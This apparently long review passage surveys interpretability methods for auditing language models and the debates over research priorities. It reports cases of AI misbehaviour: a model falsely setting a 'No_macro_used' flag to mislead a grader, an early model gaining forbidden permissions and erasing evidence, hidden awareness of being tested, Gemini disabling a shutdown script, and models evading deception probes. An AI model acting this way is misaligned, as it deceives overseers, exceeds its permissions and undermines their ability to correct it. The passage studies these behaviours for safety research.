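These results are compatible because training rewards descriptions that identify an activation, even if they describe it incorrectly. This is the central objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026). For example, an invented reference to a Korean king may help the reconstructor if the text is about a Korean dynasty. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system by Chalnev, whose descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, though linear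 probes still classified the same activations better.

Training can also fail to reward a true statement. In an example from Lek and colleagues, an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" correctly rules out two of the four directions, but the reconstructor must output a single direction. Because right and left average to zero, its expected squared error is 2 whichever direction it outputs, the same as without the description.

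Researchers have several ways to check a description:

- **Compare it with the text.** This catches invented names and quotations, but cannot check claims about the model's reasoning.
- **Look for repetition.** Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at neighbouring tokens, and that broad themes were more reliable than details.
- **Delete a claim and reconstruct the activation again.** Removing true claims does more damage on average, but the result is too noisy to settle individual cases.
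- **Edit the description and intervene on the model.** The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of Claude Opus 4.6 planning a rhyme, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The rhyme changed as predicted about half the time.

The last check is the most informative for claims about reasoning because it tests whether the description corresponds to something the model uses. But it is slow and can fail even when the description is right, for example if the model stores its plan in another layer.

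Better reconstruction does not seem to reduce false claims. Anthropic's team found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had more success with a short final stage of training in which an AI judge rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. They also found that long training made NLAs worse at some auditing tasks, presumably because details that help the reconstructor do not always help an auditor.

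### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Planted flaws may be unusually easy to find by examining a model's internals, because narrow retraining tends to leave a clear trace in its activations. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for odd behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30, which showed that the original names had caused the mistake.

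The researchers collected many such cases and asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder, all of which had helped in auditing games. None of these tools improved the predictions. This held for two target models, for agents from three developers, and after an AI had spent a night trying to improve how the agents used the tools.

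The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but seldom connected them. Only 0.6% of the relevant NLA outputs explicitly described one as causing the other. The study does not cover every use of interpretability, because it did not let the agents change prompts or activations, which could have given them the answer directly. But its results are a serious warning against assuming that success with planted flaws will carry over to natural ones. They deserve some weight because most of the team work at Anthropic, which developed the NLAs.

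### What Anthropic has found in Claude

Anthropic uses these methods on its own models before release. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one conversation, NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, the most obvious hint of Russian, and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that the training data contained prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language, and they later found such data. This is one of the field's best practical results because the descriptions led to a cause that the team could confirm without them.

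In another case, a calculation tool gave Opus 4.6 the wrong answer, 492, and the model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

Anthropic's most important use of NLAs has been to look for signs that a model recognises a test without saying so, which would make its good behaviour in the test less reassuring. Anthropic reports such signs in 16% of tests for destructive actions during coding and 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. In the destructive-action tests, the model never said it might be in a test.

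Nobody can check these figures against what the model "believed", so the team tested whether they moved in the expected direction. Signs of awareness became more common when the researchers steered Opus 4.6 towards its representation of being tested, and less common when they steered it away. In all 11 cases, rewriting the tests to look more realistic reduced these signs or left them unchanged. These experiments make it likely that the descriptions track something real.

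The percentages are harder to interpret. The team sampled descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript and counted the transcript if any description suggested awareness. If each description had an independent 0.6% chance of doing so, about 26% of transcripts would count, since 1 − 0.994⁵⁰ ≈ 0.26. The figures are useful for comparing tests but do not show how strongly a model suspected it was being tested. In the blackmail test, the NLA descriptions revealed awareness less often than the model's own text did, apparently because the 50 points often missed the relevant passage.

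In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview included a long section on the model's internals, covering destructive actions, attempts to hide wrongdoing, and awareness of tests. According to *Section 4b*, a set of online notes on the card, Anthropic sampled transcripts during training and monitored them with sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and distress. *claude mythos preview*, a wiki page, quotes the card's estimate that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests.

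Some evidence from inside Mythos Preview helped investigators interpret actions they could already see. In one training task, the model used a macro despite instructions not to, then set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The transcript shows the false statement, but only the NLA descriptions connected it to misleading a grader. In another case, an early version gained permissions it should not have had and removed the evidence. Bazzani and Mossing report that NLA descriptions characterised the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. *Agentic AI*, a newsletter, reports that features for concealment and strategic manipulation were also active in such cases.

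Anthropic has continued this work with later models. For example, NLAs helped its researchers notice that Claude Opus 4.8, while still in training, sometimes seemed to be thinking about a grader that neither the prompt nor the reply mentioned. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 says that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless actions for a user's benefit, and that its internals indicate it is aware that these actions are transgressive.

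### Whether the findings affected a release

The closest link between this work and a deployment decision is a review that Anthropic held before widespread internal use of Mythos Preview. For the first time, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to check whether a model might damage the company's systems. According to the wiki page on the model, interpretability researchers took part alongside alignment and security staff. Anthropic approved internal use after the review.

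Anthropic then decided not to make the model generally available, according to the system card mainly because of the model's ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, which the company measured by testing its behaviour. Evidence from the model's internals contributed to the broader safety assessment, but the card does not give it as the reason for restricting the release.

Almost everything known about Claude's internals comes from Anthropic, including the findings of the global-workspace study. The company benefits if its models appear safe and its methods appear useful, although many of these findings are unflattering to the models. Replicating them would require access to Claude's activations, which ordinary customers do not have. Even a simple behavioural experiment in the NLA paper, in which Opus 4.6 gave even numbers when asked for odd ones, appears not to work with the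 public version of the model.

Outsiders have tested the method on open models. Lek and colleagues got mixed results, which support Anthropic's advice to read the descriptions for themes and confirm important findings by other means. These results do not show whether any particular finding about Mythos Preview is right.

### Persona features at OpenAI and probes at Google DeepMind

OpenAI's best-known contribution concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in unrelated situations. For example, a model trained to give harmful medical advice may start recommending self-harm or talking about taking over the world. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers used sparse autoencoders to look for the cause. According to the summary in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*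 (2026), they found individual features resembling a persona that they could use to increase or reduce the misbehaviour.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) later found a similar pattern in open models. After several models were retrained on harmful examples, they gave misaligned answers to 17–35% of test questions. Features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active, while those for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant became less active. But the researchers sorted the 200 features with the largest increases and the 200 with the largest decreases by hand, and most had no obvious connection to safety. Someone who did not already know what had gone wrong would have found the important features much harder to recognise.

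The 2026 study of the persona subspace examines whether retraining creates the bad persona or activates an existing one. It identified the relevant directions before training any misaligned model, then compared interventions on them with matched random controls. The study concludes that the persona already existed. If so, a developer could monitor these directions during training and investigate when they become more active. That would be a practical warning system, but its value would depend on the rate of false alarms, since harmless text often contains sarcasm and role-play that could also activate these directions.

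Google DeepMind already uses probes in a Gemini product to detect misuse by users. Unlike Anthropic's audits, these probes don't test the model for hidden aims.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw, and an audit that never raises false alarms finds nothing. If the audit detects 15% of such flaws, as the best NLA result might suggest, the chance of a flaw falls only to 8.6%:

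(0.1 × 0.85) / (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9) ≈ 0.086

With the 58% success rate of the best tool in *AuditBench*, it would fall to 4.5%. Repeating the audit would help, but if every run has the same blind spot, it would help less than independent runs would.

Real audits also raise false alarms. The *AuditBench* investigator made ten guesses and needed only one to be right. The researchers knew which guess was right, but an auditor of a real model would have to investigate all ten.

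The larger difficulty is that nobody knows how often flaws that arise naturally are detected. The available rates come from flaws that researchers planted, and even these vary widely with the training method. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools was 51% for the easiest group of models and 22% for the hardest. A natural flaw may be harder to detect if it developed gradually over a long training run. Describers could also miss it because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note, a model may be unable to put the trigger for a hidden behaviour into words, even when other methods can detect the trigger.

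Finding a problem shows that a method can work, and investigators can confirm the problem in other ways, as they did by locating the faulty training data behind the Russian replies. When an audit finds nothing, it rules out only the kinds of flaw that the method would probably have found, so it does not show that the model is safe. Researchers have not yet established which kinds of natural flaw these methods would probably find.

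## What researchers expect, and the arguments over where to put effort

Nobody has yet measured how often these methods find natural flaws, so funders and research leaders have to rely partly on expert opinion when they decide what to support.

### A survey of research priorities

The most relevant survey comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of work on AI reliability and security, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. The team encouraged them to skip areas they did not know well. For each area, they gave their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5:

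- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage.
- **Tractability:** an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable advances.

The team multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. It then ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings for each statement. The table shows areas close to mechanistic interpretability, plus one other for comparison.

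| Research area | Importance (number of ratings) | Tractability (number of ratings) | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring language-model agents (for comparison) | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.7 | 4 |
| Mechanistic understanding and limits of language-model reasoning | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 17.5 | 12 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.5 | 13 |
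| Changing pretraining to improve interpretability | 4.00 (5) | 3.80 (5) | 15.2 | 27 |
| Developmental interpretability (how mechanisms form in training) | 3.75 (8) | 3.29 (7) | 12.3 | 50 |
| Interpretability foundations | 3.38 (8) | 3.43 (7) | 11.6 | 55 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.9 | 60 |

These experts apparently preferred testing and using interpretability methods to finding more features and circuits. They agreed unusually closely about testing and using methods, but finding features and circuits divided them more than all but one other area. Only two sets of seven ratings fit the published average and variance for the importance of feature and circuit analysis: 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1 and 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1. In both sets, most of the seven considered the area important, two or three thought it hardly mattered, and nobody was neutral.

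Each area received so few ratings that one expert could change its rank considerably. Feature and circuit analysis ranked 60th, but it would have ranked 49th if one expert who gave it a 1 for importance had given it a 5. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the tractability question also puts slow or expensive research at a disadvantage, and they suggest that understanding how models reason probably needs a larger programme over more years. The survey is also old for this field, since it closed just before Anthropic published its attribution graphs and DeepMind reported that simple probes had outperformed its sparse autoencoders.

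More recent opinions have been gathered less systematically. In his newsletter, TheZvi, Zvi Mowshowitz collected reactions to Cammarata's October 2026 essay on readable neurons. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought the day the essay was published might be among the most important in the history of deep learning. Another commentator noticed that much of the excitement came from OpenAI staff who do not work on interpretability, while interpretability researchers called the essay "fine". The specialists may have understood the evidence better, or they may have been reluctant to give up an assumption behind their own work.

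### Amodei's goal for 2027

The best-known target is Anthropic's aim for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He eventually wants a tool, which he compares to an MRI scan, that would be very likely to find many kinds of problem, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit. Developers would scan a model, retrain it, and scan it again to see whether the retraining had worked.

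Amodei's forecast is more cautious than the 2027 goal. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability can reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced AI within 5–10 years (between 2030 and 2035).

By late 2026, no published result showed that the 2027 goal was close. Without access to the training data, AI agents given a tool that describes a model's activations rarely found a planted motive, and such tools did not help them predict odd behaviour that nobody had planted. Anthropic now uses such tools before releasing models and has found real problems with them, but a few confirmed cases are not enough to estimate how often the tools detect a problem.

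The goal is also hard to score because nobody has a list of all of a model's problems. A developer could estimate the detection rate by recording what its internal tools flagged before each release and comparing that record with the problems found afterwards. If users and later audits found 50 serious problems and the tools had flagged 30 of them, the rate would be 60%. The estimate would still leave out problems nobody found, and it would need to be accompanied by a count of false alarms.

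Neel Nanda has become more pessimistic. According to Wiblin's summary of their 2025 interview, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead" and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. His view deserves some weight because he helped found the field and once held that vision. Amodei also knows the work well, but he runs a company that benefits if people believe its models will soon be easier to inspect. Funders can learn little from either forecast without knowing the reasons behind it.

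### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao, first author of OpenAI's studies of the GPT-4 dictionary and of weight-sparse transformers, defends the ambitious aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). His main analogy is with fixing software. A programmer can print a few intermediate values and guess what is wrong, but a debugger lets the programmer inspect the program as it runs and often reveals several false assumptions at once. Gao thinks researchers most need the equivalent of a debugger when two explanations predict the same behaviour. For example, an honest model and a scheming one, which hides its aims until it can act on them, might answer every test question the same way.

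He also argues that understanding stays useful longer than a technique that merely works. Advanced AI will probably look very different from current models, and someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

Gao argues that there are many ways to measure progress towards full understanding, although people often object that there are none. One test replaces activations with values simulated from written explanations, as Bricken and colleagues described. Another, causal scrubbing, swaps activations between inputs wherever the explanation implies that the swap should make no difference. Gao says that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests he and others can think of, so researchers use weaker tests, which they can make stricter over time.

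As evidence of progress, Gao compares the name circuit in GPT-2 Small with the circuits in weight-sparse models. The name circuit's attention heads have 1,664 channels in total, while the newer circuits use about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. Gao concedes that the comparison is uneven because his team trained its models to be readable. He hopes the approach could lead to a fully interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, and that studying it would show researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2.

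This plan depends on findings from small models carrying over to large ones, and on large models having enough compact structure for people to understand them. Gao admits that full understanding might be impossible.

One commenter on the essay thinks it almost certainly is. A model absorbs so much detail about the world that no person could keep all of it in mind. Looking up only the parts relevant to one question is not enough, because an unexamined part of the network might change the answer. The commenter once hoped that informal arguments could rule out most such surprises, but became less optimistic because of complications like the backup and negative heads in the name circuit. The commenter also asks how aiming only for an explanation that is usually right would differ from pragmatic interpretability.

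Another commenter replies that simpler methods are limited. Suppose a probe detects deception and a developer retrains the model until the probe no longer detects any. The training may have removed the deception or moved it to activations that the probe does not read. Using the probe only to choose between finished models is safer, but repeated selection can still favour models that evade it. Amodei's plan to alternate between scanning and treatment also carries this risk. Someone who understood the mechanism behind the deception could correct the cause instead of training against the probe's signal.

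That is a good argument for wanting more than a probe, but nobody has shown that a detailed explanation would be harder to evade. Training that hides deception from a probe might also hide it from circuit analysis. The commenter's case also depends on having enough time, because "promising" here means research that could produce useful results after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

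Goodfire, the startup where Cammarata works, is optimistic for more empirical reasons. In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), Eric Ho points out that models in very different fields contain structure that people can recognise. For example, researchers could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. Biologists have learned a lot from indirect and imperfect measurements, whereas interpretability researchers can record everything in a network and repeat any experiment. Ho also thinks the field has barely started, since his best guess is that fewer than 150 people work on it full time. Wiblin's summary gives a figure in the hundreds, perhaps because it uses a looser definition.

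Complete access to a network gives researchers an advantage over biologists, but even the small clock-arithmetic network was not easy to understand. Most of the examples of structure are also ones people knew how to look for. Ho acknowledges that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers can ultimately explain, and his company's business depends on it being a large share.

### Starting from a safety task

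Nanda's team at Google DeepMind no longer mainly aims to reverse-engineer models almost completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team recommends starting from a goal that would make advanced AI safer, then choosing a "proxy task", an objective test that researchers can run on current models. Success on a good proxy should make people more confident of reaching the real goal. For example, someone who wants to catch scheming models might practise uncovering secrets planted in current models.

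The team also recommends that researchers try prompting, steering, probes and reading the model's written reasoning before they build anything more complicated, an approach that *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls method minimalism.

DeepMind's main example is Anthropic's safety testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers found a direction associated with this awareness and subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) concludes that simple steering worked better here than more complex methods. The 8% figure is informative only if the subtraction removed the model's awareness of being tested without causing misbehaviour in some other way, so comparisons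 with random directions matter here, as they do for single neurons.

In another case, the simplest method, reading the model's written reasoning, was enough to explain its behaviour, and researchers didn't need to examine its activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems and had been told that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers found from its reasoning that it was confused about which instruction took priority, although its behaviour had looked like self-preservation. When they stated that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

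The team's own work on sparse autoencoders shows why it wants a test from the start. During 2024 it found designs that reconstructed activations more accurately, but it could not say what the added accuracy was good for. It learned much more from trying the autoencoders on practical tasks, where they often did worse than simpler methods. It now thinks it could have learned this sooner.

The argument for this approach is strongest if time is short and the first dangerous systems resemble current language models. The team considers both plausible. It adds that studying the most advanced models makes sense even if the technology changes, because researchers can adapt as it does.

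Critics object that important discoveries rarely start with a plan for using them. One commenter asks what would have happened if Newton or Darwin had considered only work likely to produce useful results within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* adds that working with a model's internals takes extra effort but has to compete with methods that don't require it, so the projects that continue are the ones that beat a baseline, whether or not anyone learned how the model works.

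DeepMind's team replies that a proxy task can itself test understanding. Such tasks include finding a goal planted in a model and testing any new prediction that could prove an explanation wrong. The team also wants some researchers to follow their curiosity, although its members disagree about how many. They think the field already has too much of this work because many researchers enjoy it most. They suggest checking after about two weeks whether an exploratory project looks promising.

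Their best example, the work on Sonnet 4.5, is good evidence for testing results on a practical task but weaker evidence for choosing the task first. Jack Lindsey, whose team did the work, told them that he finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not very helpful during the research. His team often starts with an odd behaviour and tries many tools until it understands it. DeepMind regards the team as unusually good at this and expects most researchers to need more discipline.

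The two camps are less divided than they sound. Gao thanks Nanda for comments on his essay, and both Nanda and Lindsey helped Sharkey and colleagues compile the list of open problems. They disagree more specifically about the value of studying small models. DeepMind's team expects work on networks like GPT-2 Small to turn up quirks that do not generalise, so it holds such projects to a higher standard, whereas Gao wants to understand a model of about that size completely. Researchers could test who is right by using mechanisms found in small models to predict unexpected failures in frontier ones. OpenAI's bracket-counting circuit has passed an easier version of this test, since the error researchers predicted from it also occurred in ordinary models of similar ability.

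### The case for spending less

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think the field should get fewer resources. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they describe AI models as complex systems, whose behaviour comes from countless weak interactions. They see no reason to expect AI to differ from the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracking each molecule, or from human decisions, which psychologists explain without adding up every neuron's contribution.

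They also point out that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If such a short explanation captured how the model works, they argue, someone could presumably build a far smaller model that works just as well. The explanation must therefore leave something out, probably the unusual cases where no simple rule gives the right answer. Those are often the cases that matter for safety. An account of how a model refuses harmful requests could be right 99.9% of the time and still be wrong about 1,000 requests in every million.

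Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record up to May 2025. They call the returns "roughly nonexistent" and recommend planning on the assumption that the approach will fail. One early method highlighted the parts of an image that seemed most important to a classifier's decision, but a 2020 study found that the highlights barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the network. DeepMind later spent months locating the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight model, that were involved in a single task. When the team changed the task's format slightly, those parts explained the model's behaviour less well.

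They would rather study representations spread over many neurons and use them directly to make models more honest or harder to misuse. Hendrycks has worked on this approach, called representation engineering, so he also has a stake in the comparison.

For many purposes, an explanation does not have to summarise the whole model, although the argument about size assumes that it does. For example, one sentence about half-translated training data explained why Claude had answered English prompts in Russian. The argument is much stronger against a promise to show that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, because that claim depends on every unusual case.

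Christopher Potts, the Stanford researcher who criticised the lack of rigorous evaluation in Cammarata's essay, disputes the claim of poor returns in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a method for explaining an image classifier to design a better one. More recently, the discovery of induction heads helped researchers improve state space models, an alternative to transformers. These benefits are real, but they improve what AI can do, and someone who funds interpretability for safety might even see them as harmful if they speed up progress and leave less time for safety work.

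Much of the best evidence since May 2025 fits the sceptics' preference for studying larger patterns. Probes, persona directions and the shared workspace in Claude all involve representations spread over many neurons, and researchers found them without listing a model's circuits. But activation describers and work on single neurons have also produced results that Hendrycks and Hiscott gave little reason to expect. Their advice to assume failure now looks too strong, though their warning about rare cases still holds.

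### A partly independent check

Nanda gave a more modest reason to keep investing in interpretability in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025), a few months before his team announced its new approach. Writing in a personal capacity, he said he did not expect current research to produce highly reliable ways to check superintelligent systems, with or without interpretability. He objected to the idea that looking inside a model is the one true way to detect deception. He thinks people often reach that view because they notice how unreliable behavioural tests are but forget to hold interpretability to the same standard. He would combine the two, hoping they fail in different ways.

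How much an internal method adds to behavioural tests depends on how many of the same flaws both find. Suppose there are 100 flaws. Behavioural tests find 60, and an internal method finds 20 when used alone.

| Which flaws the internal method finds | Total found |
|---|---|
| Only flaws that behavioural tests also find | 60 |
| Flaws unrelated to what behavioural tests find | 68 |
| Only flaws that behavioural tests miss | 80 |

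Nanda's argument therefore depends on how many of the 40 missed flaws the internal method finds, which studies seldom report. In one of the encouraging cases, the steering experiment revealed misalignment in Sonnet 4.5 after behavioural tests had stopped finding any. But in *AuditBench*, internal tools made the investigator slightly less successful on the models with the strongest training against confessing. A bad lead can take up time that the investigator would have spent on better ones.

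A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that even if researchers detect deception from a model's activations, they may not be able to convince anyone else. A high probe score might not be enough to make a company cancel a release. The commenter adds that interpretability does not obviously help developers safely use a model they already know is scheming.

Internal evidence is more persuasive when it leads to something outsiders can check. For example, people can read the faulty training data behind Claude's Russian replies without trusting the descriptions that pointed to it. A scheming model might not leave evidence that outsiders can check this way.

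Nanda's favourite tool for this mixed approach is the probe. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he calls himself "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and boring, and they work. He also wants researchers to use interpretability to investigate worrying behaviour and determine whether it deserves concern, much as his team did with Gemini's resistance to shutdown.

### AI agents as interpretability researchers

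All of these arguments depend on assumptions about what the work costs, and AI agents could change that cost. If agents could reliably do for a few dollars what took Gao's team a researcher-day per circuit, explaining 10,000 behaviours would become an ordinary project.

Agents already do some routine work, such as describing neurons and grouping the nodes of attribution graphs. Ho says Goodfire's agents have shown promising results in its research but gives no figures. The published evidence is mixed, since *AuditBench*'s investigator missed useful clues, and an agent that appears to discover a published circuit may be remembering it.

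If agents could explain behaviours with little effort, people would also have many explanations to check. Suppose agents explain 10,000 behaviours, and a researcher checks 300 of the explanations at random and finds no mistakes. At a day per check, this takes 300 days. The researcher can then be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, which still allows about 100 wrong explanations. This estimate is too optimistic if the researcher and the agents miss the same mistakes, or if the agents have learned to write explanations that look convincing.

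Automation should help most where a computer can score an explanation without judging how plausible it sounds. For example, it can measure how well a description predicts new activations, or test whether a proposed circuit survives adversarial ablation. An AI agent can try thousands of ideas and keep those that pass. It will also find weaknesses in the score, so researchers would need tests it has not seen, including unpublished networks whose mechanisms are known.

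This would favour the ambitious programme more than the others, because the resources it needs are one of its main problems. Cammarata's claim that each labelled neuron makes the next one easier to understand supports the same conclusion. But if people cannot read the finished explanation, they will have to ask another AI system what it means, and will then depend on that system. Another commenter on Nanda's post worries that even if the method worked 99.999% of the time, people would have handed over part of the oversight to machines.

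In June 2026 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his co-author West gave a related warning that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems in cycles that "can outpace human understanding", according to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*. People can still see the results, but the mechanisms become harder to explain. Horvitz and West suggest that systems that contribute to their own development should produce explanations and supporting information for people to examine. That would help only if someone could check the explanations independently, since a system's account of its own workings may be mistaken or deceptive.

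They also worry that agents communicating with each other could drift away from language that people understand. This matters for the pragmatic position, which relies heavily on reading what a model writes. The shutdown study took little effort because Gemini's output described its confusion in plain English. If future models reason in a form that nobody can read, researchers will lose one of their easiest methods, and methods that work from activations will become more valuable.

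### How much time there is

Amodei describes a race between interpretability and AI capabilities. When he wrote his essay, he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and he expected a reliable "MRI" for models between 2030 and 2035. On these dates, the MRI would arrive at least three years after the AI. He suggests that restricting exports of advanced chips to China could give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use for interpretability. Even the whole lead would not close the gap. Amodei argues that partial progress still helps, because each advance improves the chance of finding a problem.

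A short deadline favours work that is useful at every stage, so people who agree about every experiment in the field can still disagree about what to fund if they expect different deadlines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full understanding would be worth 20 times as much as a good set of probes, but needs eight more years and then has a 25% chance of success. Its expected value is 20 × 0.25 = 5 times that of the probes if there are eight years left, and zero if there are fewer. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of having eight years should therefore prefer the ambitious project (5 × 0.5 = 2.5), while someone who puts the chance at 10% should prefer the probes (5 × 0.1 = 0.5).

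If AI agents could do the eight years' work in two, the second person might change sides. But the same agents would probably also speed up the development of more capable models. The case for changing sides therefore depends on whether agents would speed up interpretability more than model development, which nobody has measured.

The example exaggerates the conflict because a field can support both kinds of work. The first few people to work on a neglected method usually add more than the next few to join a popular one. DeepMind's team wants the next researcher to choose pragmatic work, but does not want everyone to abandon the alternative.

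### The directions compared

The positions above are about strategy, and each could include several kinds of research. The table compares the main directions by what they have achieved and what would show that they are not working.

| Direction | What it would deliver | Best evidence so far | Main weakness | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Cheap monitoring for known problems | 2.6% overall error at detecting cyberattack requests, against 2.0% for a language model that costs over 10,000 times as much | Needs labelled examples and may fail on new kinds of input | Attackers who adapt can routinely evade probes trained on varied data |
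| Activation describers | Readable clues about what a model is considering | Descriptions of Claude that led to faulty training data | Many false details, at rates that better reconstruction does not reduce | They still fail to help explain natural behaviour after their false claims become rare |
| Sparse autoencoders | Suggestions of concepts nobody thought to look for | A feature that exposed a flaw in DeepMind's data on harmful requests | Repeated runs find different features | A language model that reads the same text suggests equally useful concepts |
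| Labelled neurons and their circuits | An account built from the network's own parts | Descriptions that reversed 73% of the damage from removing a neuron's strong activations | Small errors accumulate when many neurons work together | Independent audits with a fixed standard find unrelated meanings in most neurons |
| Splitting the weights | Mechanisms for a whole network, including attention | A decomposition of a small language model with 67 million weights | The readable version performs like a model with an eighth of the training | The loss in performance grows steeply in larger models |
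| Training networks to be sparse | Circuits small enough to check by hand | Circuits one-sixteenth of the usual size, one of which predicted a new error | Models need 100 to 1,000 times the usual computing power | Ordinary models turn out to use different mechanisms for the same tasks |
| Large-scale structure | A few quantities that describe a model's reasoning or character | Swapping one intermediate concept changed Claude's answer as predicted on 70% of two-step questions | Leaves at least 90% of the variance in activations undescribed | The same patterns appear in random networks, or fail to appear in other developers' models |
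| Estimates from the weights | The probability of failures too rare to test for | Far smaller errors than sampling in shallow random networks | No comparable success with trained networks | Sampling remains better on trained networks, even small ones |

Some of the results in the last column would take little effort to obtain. A university group could look for workspace-like patterns in a random network, or audit a few hundred neurons in an open model against a standard published in advance. Testing activation describers on natural flaws will take longer, because someone first has to find enough of those flaws by other means.
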